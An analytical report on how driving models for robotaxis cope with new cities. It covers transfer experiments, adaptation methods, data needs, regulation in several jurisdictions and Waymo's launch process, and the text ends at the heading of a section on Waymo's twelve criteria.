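In *ScenePilot-4K*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran the widest test of driving side. They collected 3,847 hours of online driving videos from 63 countries and regions, then trained a vision-language model only on countries with right-hand traffic and tested it on countries with left-hand traffic. The model scored 89.24 out of 100 for scene understanding, 75.11 for spatial perception and 58.53 for motion planning. They conclude that the change of driving side affects planning more than perception.

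Planning may be the hardest task everywhere, so a low planning score doesn't by itself show a loss. The table compares the result with two others for the same type of model. One was trained and tested on all regions, and the other was trained in China and tested in the United States, where traffic also keeps right.

| Score | All regions | Right-hand to left-hand countries | China to United States |
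|---|---|---|---|
| Scene understanding | 89.15 | 89.24 | 87.34 |
| Spatial perception | 74.46 | 75.11 | 74.56 |
| Motion planning | 51.24 | 58.53 | 59.69 |
| Choice of action (part of motion planning) | 29.52 | 10.95 | 11.69 |

The overall planning score was higher after the change of driving side than for the model trained on all regions. The test scenes differ, so this doesn't show that the change helped, but it gives no sign of a general loss in planning. The only sharp drop was in the score for choice of action, which measures whether the model correctly predicts the driver's next manoeuvre, such as braking or turning left.

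Driving side is unlikely to be the main cause of that fall, because the score was almost as low for transfer from China to the United States. The score was also close to chance, which would be 11% if an answer combines one of three speed changes with one of three directions. The models trained on fewer countries may have failed to learn the task at all, for reasons unrelated to local traffic conventions.

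Both perception scores held steady, so these results give little support for calling the loss a perception problem. However, the perception questions cover topics such as the weather, road type, level of risk and positions of other road users. They don't cover which way a lane runs or who has priority, which a model would be more likely to get wrong after a change of driving side. The labels also came mostly from other AI models, so some of the agreement with them may reflect shared mistakes.

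### A zebra crossing in London

Eastern Eye's *Waymo fleet trains on London's unique streets ahead of driverless taxi rollout* reports that Waymo included British zebra crossings in its cars' early training in the city, before the cars began driving themselves there with specialists at the wheel. The crossings are marked by Belisha beacons, which are striped poles topped with flashing yellow globes. The crossings have no red light to stop traffic, and drivers and pedestrians often rely on eye contact.

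The stripes and beacons at British zebra crossings are easy to detect but also easy to misinterpret. Belisha beacons flash whether or not anyone is waiting, while some American crossings have yellow lights that flash only after a pedestrian presses a button. A model trained on the American lights could learn that flashing means someone is about to cross, and then brake at empty zebra crossings in London.

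The rule also depends on where the pedestrian is. Drivers must give way to anyone already on the crossing, and the Highway Code says they should also give way to people waiting to cross. A person standing beside the crossing may be waiting to cross or waiting for a bus or a friend, and no sign or signal indicates which.

Before a pedestrian steps out, the car's software has to determine whether to brake. At 20 mph, gentle braking at 3 metres per second squared takes about 13 metres and 3 seconds. A pedestrian standing a metre from the kerb can reach the road in 0.7 seconds, so a car that waits until the pedestrian steps out will have to brake hard or may not stop in time. A car that stops for everyone near a crossing avoids this but will hold up traffic outside every busy shop or pub.

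At a zebra crossing, a human driver can settle who goes first with a nod or a wave. A driverless car has to infer a pedestrian's intent from their position, movement and gaze, and it can signal its own intent by slowing early. The US also has crossings without signals, so Waymo's cars already have some relevant experience. But Waymo hasn't published how often its cars misjudge pedestrians at London's zebra crossings, so it isn't clear how much of this skill carries over.

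## What closes the gap, and how much local data does it take?

Labelled local data closes most of the gap, and the choice of frames and training method can matter as much as the amount of data. In the most detailed public test, a Boston planner adapted with 15% of the Singapore training data did almost as well as one adapted by standard fine-tuning on all of it. Unlabelled recordings closed between a quarter and three quarters of the gap in most tests. The best results without local recordings come from a simulator that omits perception and from a company that doesn't publish its error rates.

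### Broader training data

A developer can train on so many places that a new city resembles something already in the data. NVIDIA's PhysicalAI-Autonomous-Vehicles dataset, for example, has 1,727 hours of driving from 25 countries and more than 2,500 cities. It covers many kinds of street, but its average of about 40 minutes per city is too little to teach a model any one city well.

The largest demonstration of this approach comes from Wayve, a British developer of driving software. *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) describes the company's supervised drives in 90 cities in Europe, North America and Asia with one model and no retraining. Wayve had no earlier data from 14% of the cities (about 13) and only sparse data from partners for another 47%. A press release on the website of Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, an investor, later put the total at more than 500 cities driven "zero-shot".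 Wayve uses "zero-shot" to mean without fine-tuning for the city, so its training data may still have included the city's streets.

These drives show that one model can operate in many places with a person ready to take over. Wayve hasn't published how often that person had to take over, so nobody outside the company can calculate how much worse the model drove in the 13 new cities.

Large pretrained models may also help, since their training covers far more than driving. In Zhao and colleagues' road-sign test, CLIP lost about half as much accuracy in an unfamiliar region as a standard classifier did. The evidence for planning is less consistent. *RoCA* includes results for VLP, which uses a language model to train a planner. After training in Boston, a VLP version of the planner VAD had an L2 error of 0.63 metres in Singapore, compared with 0.78 for VAD-T, a small VAD without the language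 model. A VLP version of UniAD had an error of 0.87 metres, higher than both.

### Learning to drive from a map

NOMAD, the method proposed in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* in February 2026, uses a map of the target city but no recorded drives for training. It has four steps:

1. Train a driving policy to imitate human drivers in the source city.
2. Place simulated cars on the target city's map, with starting positions, speeds and goals that fit its speed limits and traffic density.
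3. Let copies of the policy drive all the cars. A car earns 1 point for reaching its goal and loses 0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road.
4. Update the policy to earn more points, with a penalty for moving too far from the original human-like behaviour.

For the move from Boston to Singapore, the simulator generated 25,600 traffic scenes and training took 72 hours of GPU time. The success rate rose from 42% to between 87% and 94%, depending on the saved version of the policy. The policy also drove more like Singapore's human drivers. Its realism score rose from 0.68 to about 0.76, compared with 0.81 for replayed human drives.

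Most of the improvement came from cars staying on the road. Before adaptation, 36% of the cars left the road and failed to reach their goals, and afterwards fewer than 1% did. The adaptation needed the Singapore map, since success in Singapore levelled off much lower when the same kind of training was run in Boston instead. Adding 3,200 recorded Singapore scenes to the training improved on NOMAD only modestly.

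However, a high success rate doesn't mean the driving is safe, because a car succeeds if it comes within two metres of its goal in nine seconds, even if it hits something on the way. The researchers also used a little local traffic data to estimate speed limits and traffic density, which they took from recordings in the target city. An operator could get both from other sources, and moderate errors in the density hardly changed the results.

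NOMAD adapts driving behaviour but not perception, because its simulated cars receive the positions of nearby lanes and vehicles instead of camera images or lidar scans. A car with a policy adapted this way would be able to follow a narrow Singapore lane if given its position, but it could still fail to detect the lane or a pedestrian in it.

### Self-training on unlabelled recordings

Self-training adapts a perception model using unlabelled recordings from the target city. The source-trained detector processes the recordings, and its most confident boxes become training labels, called pseudo-labels. The detector trains on them, produces a new set and repeats. The ST3D detector was trained this way and closed about three quarters of the gap between Waymo and KITTI.

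The weakness is that the detector is also trained on its own mistakes. Suppose it draws 1,000 boxes with a confidence above 0.8, but only 70% of them are right. The next round of training includes the 300 wrong boxes. If that training treats everything outside the boxes as background, the detector also learns to ignore the objects it missed. A higher threshold removes wrong boxes but leaves out more real objects. Many methods therefore exclude uncertain areas from training, which limits the damage but teaches the detector nothing about the hardest objects.

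Self-training can't correct a mistake that the detector makes confidently every time, such as drawing all cars too large. Statistical normalisation can correct this size error, and it needs only the average local car size. Another option is to have a different model produce the labels, as in the cassowary project, so that the detector isn't trained on its own errors.

*RoCA* applies a similar idea to planning. Its teacher is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that makes predictions by comparing a new case with stored ones. The teacher stores 7,168 driving situations in 112 groups, each with a path that a human driver took. It assigns a new scene to a group and predicts

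path = group average + Σ weight × (stored path − group average),

where each weight depends on how closely the scene resembles a stored situation. If the scene resembles none of them, the prediction stays near the group average and the teacher reports high uncertainty. The planner then trains to match the teacher's paths, with less weight on the uncertain ones.

Training SparseDrive-S with this teacher on Boston data alone lowered its error in Singapore from 0.904 to 0.791 metres. Adapting it with unlabelled Singapore images lowered the error further, to 0.711. Ordinary fine-tuning with all the Singapore labels reached 0.544, so *RoCA* closed 54% of the gap between 0.904 and 0.544 without using those labels. The stored paths come from human drives in datasets such as nuScenes. If they included Singapore drives, local data contributed to the result even before adaptation.

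### Redrawing Singapore as Boston

CityGen, which Qian and colleagues published in May 2026, instead uses unlabelled video from the target city to change how labelled scenes from the source city look. For a move from Singapore to Boston, the software projects a Singapore scene's lane lines and 3D boxes into each camera view, producing an outline of the street. A vision-language model describes Boston's appearance from the video, and an image generator creates a street that fits both the outline and the description. The objects stay where they were, so the Singapore labels still apply.

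Qian and colleagues trained each model first on the generated images, then on real Singapore images. The table compares the results in Boston with those from other generators. The gap is the difference in results between training on real images from Singapore alone and training on real images from both cities.

| Training images | Detection mAP | Share of gap closed | Street-map IoU | Share of gap closed |
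|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real, Singapore only | 10.18 | 0% | 43.47 | 0% |
| With MagicDriveV2 | 10.08 | −2% | 38.32 | −16% |
| With Panacea | 10.75 | 9% | 39.77 | −11% |
| With Epona | 12.29 | 34% | 46.85 | 10% |
| With CityGen, Singapore style | 11.24 | 17% | 46.12 | 8% |
| With CityGen, Boston style | 13.06 | 46% | 50.84 | 23% |
| Real, both cities | 16.45 | 100% | 76.01 | 100% |

CityGen recovered 2.88 of the 6.27 points lost in detection and 7.37 of the 32.54 points lost in street mapping. The reference model may have trained on some of the test scenes, in which case the true gaps are smaller and the shares in the table are too low.

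The version with Singapore descriptions serves as a control because it contains no information about Boston's appearance. It still produced more than a third of the gain on both tasks, presumably because the extra images made the training data more varied. The Boston style itself therefore closed about 29% of the detection gap and 15% of the street-map gap. For planning, generated images in Singapore style raised the L2 error from 1.045 to 1.169 metres, while those in Boston style lowered it to 0.984.

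CityGen did better on NDS, the overall nuScenes detection score, where it closed 87% of the gap. The boxes that matched real objects were slightly more accurate than the reference model's, so most of the remaining loss came from missed objects and false alarms.

Redrawing can also reduce the need for source data. With a fifth of the real Singapore images, the CityGen models scored 11.18 for detection and 47.88 for mapping, higher than models trained only on the full set of real Singapore images.

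The method can't teach a model about things missing from the source scenes. A redrawn Singapore street may have Boston's brick buildings and light, but its lanes keep their original layout and its cars still drive on the left. The generator can also leave out a pedestrian whose box remains in the labels, which trains the detector to find a person in an empty part of the image. The benchmark tests on all the Boston scenes in nuScenes, so any style video from the same dataset would show the test streets.

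### Adapting while the car drives

Test-time adaptation updates the model during the drive, so nobody has to collect data in the city beforehand. The method in *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (November 2026) changes only 7,680 of SparseDrive's 86 million parameters and takes about 18 milliseconds per frame.

The updates use two signals. One is the uncertainty of the model's detections, measured as entropy:

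entropy = −q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q),

where q is the confidence that an object is present. Entropy is highest at 0.5 and falls towards zero as q approaches 0 or 1. Reducing it makes the model more decisive but not necessarily more accurate. If a real pedestrian has a confidence of 0.4, the easiest way to lower the entropy is to push the confidence towards zero, and the pedestrian disappears.

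The other signal is the difference between where the model earlier planned for the car to be now and where the car actually is. The software keeps an update only if the update would have made the earlier plan more accurate, and it limits how far the parameters can move from their recent average.

The researchers adapted a Boston-trained SparseDrive to the three Singapore districts. The last column shows how much adaptation reduced the gap between the model's error in Singapore and its error of 0.61 metres in Boston.

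| District | L2 error before | L2 error after | Difference removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holland Village | 1.32 m | 1.25 m | 10% |
| One-North | 1.06 m | 0.90 m | 36% |
| Queenstown | 1.08 m | 0.98 m | 21% |

Holland Village started with the largest error and improved the least, so adaptation made the districts less equal. Collision rates fell in all three, but by a few frames at most.

Tests with artificial image noise show why the safeguards are necessary. When UniAD adapted only to match the car's motion, its paths became more accurate but its collision rate rose slightly. Without the safeguards, SparseDrive drifted so far that it did worse than with no adaptation for part of a scene. Some scenes got worse even with the safeguards.

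These tests also gave the method an advantage it wouldn't have in a driverless car. Humans drove the nuScenes cars, so the method was comparing the model's plan with what a competent driver did. When the model is driving, the car goes roughly where the model sends it. If the model plans to drift into the wrong lane and the car follows, the planned and actual positions match, and the method misses the error.

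Five models also controlled a car in simulation, on ten routes with noisy images. All five got better driving scores after adaptation. One collided on four routes instead of seven, while another still collided on eight. For models with several possible settings, the table reports the one that scored best after adaptation. The test also measured adaptation to noise rather than to a new city.

A model that updates its parameters while driving is hard to approve. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for its intended use, and much of the evidence comes from testing a particular version. Once the parameters change, the car is running an untested version. Two cars that started the day with the same software could respond differently to the same pedestrian by the afternoon, and investigators would need a record of every update to reconstruct a crash.

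In the nuScenes tests, the model returned to its original parameters after each 20-second scene, so the results don't show what would happen over a full day. The limit on each update doesn't prevent gradual change, because it is measured from a recent average that moves with the parameters. An operator could instead limit how far the parameters can move from the approved version, or collect the proposed changes and test them before release. Testing first would make approval easier, but the car could no longer adapt immediately.

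### How many labels does a planner need?

*RoCA* provides the clearest measurements of how error falls as local data increases. It adapts the Boston-trained SparseDrive-S with 5%, 10%, 15% or all of the Singapore training data, choosing frames either at random or where the Gaussian process is most uncertain. The table gives the L2 error in Singapore in metres.

| Singapore data | Plain fine-tuning, random | Plain fine-tuning, uncertain | *RoCA*, random | *RoCA*, uncertain |
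|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.904 | 0.904 | 0.791 | 0.791 |
| 5% | 0.891 | 0.828 | 0.707 | 0.673 |
| 10% | 0.839 | 0.815 | 0.656 | 0.604 |
| 15% | 0.823 | 0.793 | 0.633 | 0.561 |
| All | 0.544 | 0.544 | 0.492 | 0.492 |

If the data is the 12,435 Singapore training frames in nuScenes, 5% is about 620 frames and 15% is about 1,870. The frames are half a second apart, so the full set covers less than two hours of driving.

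Plain fine-tuning on a random 15% of the Singapore data closed only 23% of the gap between no adaptation and fine-tuning on all of it. *RoCA* closed 75% of the gap with 15% chosen at random and 95% with 15% chosen by uncertainty. Part of this advantage comes from better training in Boston, which had already closed 31% of the gap before the planner received any Singapore data.

Choosing frames the model was uncertain about saved about a third of the labels. With either training method, 10% of the frames, chosen by uncertainty, gave a lower error than 15% chosen at random. But the operator still has to drive through the city and record everything before the software can pick them, so the method saves labelling and training time but not driving time.

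Labelled images were also much more efficient than unlabelled ones. *RoCA* reached 0.707 metres with a random 5% of the labels, compared with 0.711 after adaptation without labels. Labelling a few hundred frames, where possible, may be a better use of a developer's time than refining an unsupervised method.

These percentages may not apply to other models or tasks. Fine-tuning VAD-T on all the Singapore data barely helped, so the amount of data isn't the only constraint. A planner's main label is the path the human driver took, which the car can record automatically, whereas someone has to draw or check the boxes for a detector. The test also measures average error on ordinary streets, and a sample of 620 frames might contain no ambulances, roadworks or people in wheelchairs.

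### Does the source city get worse?

Fine-tuning a model on a new city can erase some of what it learned in the old one, because it changes parameters the model uses in both. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. For instance, a planner that learns to keep left in Singapore might start to drift left in Boston.

*RoCA* doesn't report the adapted planner's score in Boston, so we don't know how much performance it lost there, if any. In the test-time adaptation study, L2 error fell by an average of 1.9% when five models adapted to nuScenes images without added noise. This suggests that brief adaptation does little harm in familiar conditions, but the study didn't include a model adapted in Singapore and then returned to Boston.

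Forgetting matters even for an operator that never returns to the source city. The original training data may include rare events, such as a fallen tree or a child running after a ball, that a small local sample lacks. A model could get better on typical Singapore streets but worse at recognizing these events, and its average score would still rise.

Developers can reduce the risk by mixing source data into the new training, though this takes more computing time. They can also penalise large changes, as NOMAD does, or keep a separate version of the model for each city, which protects the old version but leaves more versions to test and maintain. Whichever they choose, they should test the adapted model in both cities.

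### What Wayve has reported about new countries

Companies rarely publish how much data a new country requires. Wayve has, but its figures are self-reported and based on an internal measure that it hasn't fully explained.

Autonomous Vehicle International reports that Wayve collected 500 hours of American data over eight weeks to move its model from Britain to the United States. The model then approached its British performance in city and motorway driving, having learned local behaviour such as turning right on red. Wayve also says that training on British, American and German data together worked better in every region than training on local data alone. EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI* reports that Wayve then refined the model with local data in Germany because of the high-speed Autobahns and snowy weather.

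In Japan, Wayve's model completed its first drives on the day it arrived, and its performance doubled within a month (UKTN, 2025). EVMagz adds that only 1% of the data was local at that point. After three months, Wayve had a single model for all its markets, with 2% of its training data from Japan. The company doesn't give the total amount of data, so these percentages can't be converted into hours.

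Wayve reports that performance eventually improved by 275% in Japan, 210% in the United States, 190% in Germany and 150% in Britain. The gains in the older markets are the best public sign that adding a country needn't make a model worse elsewhere. However, Wayve may have improved the model in other ways during the same period, which could have masked any forgetting.

A new type of vehicle also needs its own data. EV Magazine reports that 100 hours of data from a new type of vehicle improved performance eightfold, so an operator that changes country and vehicle together should plan to collect data for both.

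The 500 hours in the United States are nearly 300 times the Singapore training data in nuScenes, but they are only about nine hours of driving a day, which a few cars could manage. An end-to-end model can learn directly from the drivers' recorded paths. A developer with a separate detector would have 3.6 million frames at two frames per second, far too many to label by hand, and would have to choose which ones are worth labeling.

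## What do standards and regulators require when the operating area changes?

In many places an operator needs permission before it starts service in a new city, but neither the main standards nor the laws set a minimum amount of local data for a perception model. The operator decides how much is enough and justifies that decision in a safety case, which some regulators examine closely and others never see.

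### Approval for a described set of conditions

A regulator can't test a driving system on every street, so it approves the system for an operational design domain described in writing. The definition of this domain in Justia's *California Code of Regulations* mentions geographic area, roadway type and speed range. The weakness is that the description covers the streets but not the training data, which also affects the model's behaviour.

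Suppose an operator in Phoenix describes its domain as "urban roads, up to 45 mph, light rain". Much of Singapore fits that description too.

| Condition | In Phoenix | In Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Urban roads | Wide streets on a grid, traffic on the right | Often narrower streets, traffic on the left |
| Up to 45 mph | Limits posted in mph | Limits posted in km/h, mostly 50 to 70 |
| Light rain | Rare, on roads that are usually dry | Common all year, often before or after a downpour |

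The operator can fix part of this by adding "right-hand traffic" to the description, which would exclude Singapore. The rain problem would remain even in Phoenix, where the description is accurate but the data include few wet roads. If a tenth of the frames in the Waymo Open Dataset were recorded at night, and wet frames (0.6% of the total) were equally common by day and by night, about 0.06% of all frames would show a wet street at night. That is 60 frames in 100,000, or half a minute of driving at two frames per second.

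Local driving habits are even harder to describe. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) records a proposal by WMG, a department of the University of Warwick, to correct draft UN guidance on safety cases. WMG pointed out that the operational design domain doesn't include a definition of traffic behaviour, and said the guidance should therefore mention behaviour separately. It also wanted the text to cover traffic density and new types of road user. Two cities can therefore have identical operational design domain descriptions even though their drivers merge, queue and give way differently.

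### What the technical standards ask about data

Four technical documents deal with different parts of the problem. They are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

| Document | Data coverage | Change of area |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Find conditions that cause unsafe behaviour and show that the remaining risk is acceptable | Repeat the analysis for new conditions and keep monitoring in use |
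| ISO/PAS 8800 | Set requirements for datasets and check them for gaps | Reassess the model and data when the inputs or intended use change |
| ISO 34503 | No requirement for training data | Describe the new area in the same terms as the old one |
| UL 4600 | Argue in the safety case that training and test data represent the domain | Work out which parts of the safety case the change affects and update them |

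ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers systems that behave unsafely even though nothing has broken. Volvo's kangaroo problem is an example, since the camera and software could both work as designed and still misjudge the animal's distance. The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. The developer sets its own targets for acceptable risk, then tries to make the known hazards safer and find the unknown ones. Moving to a new city complicates this work because a hazard that hardly mattered in Sweden can be common near Canberra.

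ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, addresses training data most directly of the four. It treats a dataset much like a safety-critical part, with its own specification, checks and maintenance. A developer following it would have to ask whether the data represent the intended conditions and what errors a gap could cause. It doesn't specify how many wet night scenes are enough, which would be hard for any general standard to do because the number depends on the model and its sensors.

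ISO 34503 provides a common vocabulary for roads, weather and other road users. This makes omissions in a description of an operating area easier to spot, but an operator could describe Singapore fully without having collected any images there. UL 4600, an American standard, is broader. It lists topics that a safety case must address but does not set a required test score for the perception model.

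### California's rules for a new area

California's rules, updated in April 2026, require an operator to get a permit amendment approved before deploying in a new geographic area. The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires the same approval for six other changes: a new level of automation, a new road type, a new vehicle model, a rise of more than 15 mph in maximum speed, different operating hours, and the removal of a restricted condition. A January 2026 DMV draft gave snow, fog, black ice and wet roads as examples of restricted conditions. The list doesn't include retraining the perception model, although retraining can change the car's behaviour on every street.

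For a new area, an operator of ordinary cars must submit an updated safety case and drive at least 25,000 autonomous test miles "throughout the intended operational design domain", compared with at least 50,000 for a first permit. The intended domain can include streets where the operator already runs. The mileage rule doesn't specify how many of the 25,000 miles must be in the new city, and it sets no separate minimum for rain or darkness. Twenty cars each driving 100 miles a day would finish in under two weeks, perhaps without driving in any rain.

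The mileage is useful for finding common problems but can't show that serious failures are rare. If failures occur independently at a rate r per mile, the chance of seeing none in n miles is

P(no failures) = e^(−rn).

If a particular failure does not occur in n miles, the upper limit on its rate at 95% confidence is about 3/n per mile. After 25,000 miles without that failure, the true rate could still be as high as one in about 8,300 miles. American drivers travel roughly 80 million miles per road death, so nearly all the evidence about the worst outcomes has to come from outside those 25,000 miles.

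An operator would present that evidence in the safety case. It must cover five subjects, including the safety of the intended function, which ISO 21448 addresses, and AI safety, which ISO/PAS 8800 addresses. However, California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that no single overarching safety standard exists for automated driving and that the department doesn't want to prescribe one. Manufacturers name the standards and methods they used and describe how their evidence supports the safety case, but they don't have to submit all of that evidence. The department can ask for more information and consult outside experts at its discretion, so a reviewer could request a breakdown of the training data by weather or district.

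California requires heavy trucks to complete 250,000 test miles for a new area, up to 200,000 of which may come from outside the state. The rules provide for reports on out-of-state testing in a "same or comparable" domain. As with Phoenix and Singapore, this raises the question of whether places with different weather count as comparable, because a dry Texas highway and a foggy Californian one could share a road type and speed limit.

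Regulators can also withdraw part of an approval. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the department can limit a fleet's size, location, speed or operation in bad weather. If a model performs badly in one district, the department can therefore respond without shutting down the whole service.

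### Other American states

Arizona requires much less. Under its 2021 law, a company that wants to run driverless cars submits a plan for dealing with the police and a statement that its vehicles meet certain conditions, such as following traffic law and reaching a safe stop after a failure. The law sets no minimum test mileage and requires no safety case. A company already operating in Phoenix could expand to Tucson without a new technical review by the state, even if its model had little or no data from Tucson.

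Elsewhere, the obstacle may be legal and unrelated to the model. Axios' *The potential roadblocks to Waymo's national rollout* reported in December 2025 that about half the country permitted self-driving cars, while New York and Washington, D.C., still required a human operator behind the wheel. Some other states had no law that mentioned driverless cars. A model could be well prepared for Manhattan and still not be allowed to drive there alone, so both permission and refusal are poor evidence of data coverage.

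The United States does not require a federal permit to operate automated vehicles in a new city. American manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. The federal regulator, NHTSA, is drafting guidance that may include chapters on safety cases and on following the laws of several jurisdictions (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

### The EU's vehicle rules and its AI Act

In the EU, an approval for a type of vehicle is valid in every member state. Under the 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, authorities assess whether the manufacturer's safety concept addresses the relevant traffic scenarios and review the manufacturer's validation results, especially those from simulation. Member states still decide where automated vehicles may operate, and the rules don't require them to designate areas or routes. Germany, for example, requires a state authority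 to approve each operating area.

A robotaxi could move from Munich to Lisbon under one type-approval if the approval's description covered both cities, but it would still need any permission that Portuguese law required. If the description didn't cover Lisbon, the manufacturer would first need an extension of the approval. If it did, the important question is how carefully the authority checked the evidence for cities where the car had not yet driven.

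The EU's AI Act contains a more explicit rule about geography, but it mostly doesn't apply to these vehicles. Article 10(4) requires the datasets for a high-risk AI system to reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting of its intended use, as far as its purpose requires. If the rule applied to a camera model moving to Lisbon, it could be a basis for asking whether the datasets reflect Portuguese signs and streets.

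However, Article 2(2) excludes AI covered by certain product laws, including vehicle type-approval laws, from most of the Act. Articles 107 and 109 instead require the European Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules on AI safety components. Article 10(4) could therefore influence a future type-approval rule, but it doesn't directly oblige a robotaxi manufacturer to collect data in Lisbon.

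### Britain's permits by area

Britain has begun with pilot permits for passenger services. The part of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 that covers them took effect on 15 May 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026 enter into force*, 2026). A permit can last up to five years, but the first ones will run for about 12 to 18 months (Digital Policy Alert, *Department for Transport adopted Automated Vehicles (Permits for Automated Passenger Services) Regulations*, 2026). Short permits let the government review a service's performance early, before renewing its permit.

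The government guidance *Automated passenger service permits* (2026) explains that a service resembling a taxi or minicab needs consent from every taxi licensing authority in whose area it may run. London has one such authority, but a service around another city might cross several council boundaries and need more consents, even if the streets on both sides look identical to a camera. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024) also makes it an infringement to lead passengers to believe that a permit covers a service when it couldn't, so a permit holder can't simply extend the service and keep advertising it as permitted.

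In *Automated passenger services permitting scheme*, Lightwood (2026) promised independent safety assessments of automated passenger services. These should let an outside assessor question a company's evidence for a new area, but the promise doesn't settle how much local data the assessor should expect.

### One UN regulation adopted, another pending

The UN's vehicle forum approved two sets of rules for automated driving in June 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) described them as the first global regulations of their kind. The two sets share most of their technical content but have different legal effects.

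The first is a Global Technical Regulation, a model text under an agreement that includes the United States. It doesn't bind operators until a country puts it into its own law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) says a country can decline to do so if it notifies the forum and explains why. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), from the law firm Sidley, says the United States almost certainly won't adopt the text into its regulations. Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that Canada asked in its own consultation whether Canadian driving conditions create risks that the framework misses.

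The second, UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals. It was still pending in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified those countries of the draft on 30 July. The regulation counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the countries object, so it can't take effect before the end of January 2027.

Sidley reports that the draft technical regulation requires a manufacturer to describe the geographic limits, roads, weather, lighting and other road users in its operating domain. The manufacturer must also present a safety case and monitor its vehicles after launch, but the text sets no numerical performance limits. According to a paraphrase in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), Japan's representative told the forum that the rules rely on these processes more than on strict pass/fail tests. More detailed guidance is still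 in draft and could be adopted in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

### A coverage argument for a new city

A coverage argument is the part of a safety case that explains why the evidence is good enough for the conditions in the new area. For a perception model, it would need at least these claims. The last column shows what the rules largely leave to operators, who fill the gaps with their own readiness criteria.

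| Claim | Useful evidence | Left to the operator's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| The description includes the local differences that matter | Survey drives, weather and crash records, traffic law, wildlife data | How finely to describe the area |
| The training data cover those conditions and their combinations | Counts of scenes by condition, including rare pairs such as rain at night | How many examples are enough |
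| The model works on local streets it hasn't trained on | Labelled local scenes, scored by district, object type and weather | Which scores to use and what counts as a pass |
| The car detects when it is leaving its domain | Tests at the limits, such as rain that gets heavier during a trip | The sensor readings at which it should stop |
| Undiscovered hazards are rare enough | The rate at which further driving reveals new problems | The acceptable rate, and any miles beyond the legal minimum |
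| Monitoring will find problems after launch | Near misses, interventions and changes in sensor data | When to pause service before a regulator orders it |

The third claim shows why a test result alone isn't enough to judge the risk. The Phoenix operator's detector might find 176 of 200 pedestrians on wet Singapore evenings, or 88%. If the sightings are independent, the 95% interval is about 83% to 93%. A legal test of "unreasonable risk" doesn't define an acceptable detection rate. The missed pedestrians might have been far away and visible again a moment later, or stepping off the kerb. The operator would have to trace how each miss affected the planner, and probably collect data on more wet evenings.

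A dataset could also easily appear to satisfy the second claim by including rain, darkness and cyclists, yet contain no cyclist on a dark, wet road. Listing the combinations helps, but the list grows quickly. Four road types, three kinds of weather, three light levels and five types of road user make 180 combinations, even without driving side or local habits. The operator has to choose which combinations to test separately.

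When the evidence for a claim is weak, the operator can reduce the domain. In a 2020 article for the University of York, Simon Burton, then at the supplier Bosch, argued that a developer should restrict the domain until it can make a convincing case, and should also test whether it has understood the domain. The Phoenix operator could start in Singapore in dry daylight only, on a few surveyed streets. It would then have to suspend service whenever it rained. Rain is frequent in Singapore, so the operator would face strong commercial pressure to add light rain to the domain before the data justified it.

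## How do robotaxi operators decide that a new city is ready?

Waymo decides through an internal review of twelve criteria and sets the targets itself. At that point, it always has little local evidence about serious crashes. A test fleet would need to drive more than 12 million miles without a serious-injury crash to show that it has fewer of them than human drivers. Two dozen cars would take about 14 years to drive that far. The decision therefore depends mostly on simulation, minor events and driving in other cities, and it is hard to tell how much of that evidence applies to the new streets.

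### Waymo's steps in a new city

AFP's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026) reports that Waymo planned to begin in Munich by mapping the streets and testing with specialists at the wheel. A stored map gives the car lane positions in advance, so it doesn't have to work out the layout of unfamiliar streets from live sensor data. The car still has to detect roadworks and everything that moves.

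The first drives also collect training data. Koopman reports that residents of Shoreditch, in east London, complained about Waymo cars repeatedly reversing down a narrow street at night. Waymo's product chief, Saswat Panigrahi, said the cars had been gathering data and now avoid the street because the company has enough. Waymo seems to judge area by area how much data it needs, but it hasn't published the amounts.

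Next, Waymo compares the software's driving in the new city with a "proven baseline" to check its performance and find local peculiarities, according to the company's *Safe, Routine, Ready*. Waymo doesn't define the baseline. If it is the software's own record in an established city, a worse result could mean that the new streets are unfamiliar to the software or that they are harder for everyone. Transfer experiments without a reference model have the same ambiguity. A baseline of local human drivers would at least account for the difficulty of the streets.

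When the comparison reveals a problem, Waymo refines the software. It says that each new city needs fewer of these changes, but gives no numbers. The changes go out in regular software releases, so a fix for one city could alter the driving in another, and Waymo also has to check the cities it already serves.

Simulation lets engineers repeat situations that are rare on the road. In London, Waymo (2026) used data from its early manual driving to train the software in a simulated version of the city, and tested the cars on a closed course. The software then began driving on public roads with specialists ready to take over.

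After that, the cars drive with no one at the wheel, at first without public passengers. Waymo announced this step for Miami, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando together, and said riders would follow the next year. In Denver, the first driverless rides carried only employees. Public service then starts small. Panigrahi said London would begin with a few cars in an area smaller than Waymo's test area there.

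Some of the preparation has little to do with the model. Waymo trains with local police and ambulance services months before launch, and its cars can request help from a remote operator, for instance to decide whether a person waving them through a red light has the authority to do so. Remote help is only useful if the software detects when its predictions are uncertain. The detector tested in Boston and Singapore estimated its own uncertainty less reliably in the new city, so a robotaxi company should check those estimates locally too.

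### The twelve criteria

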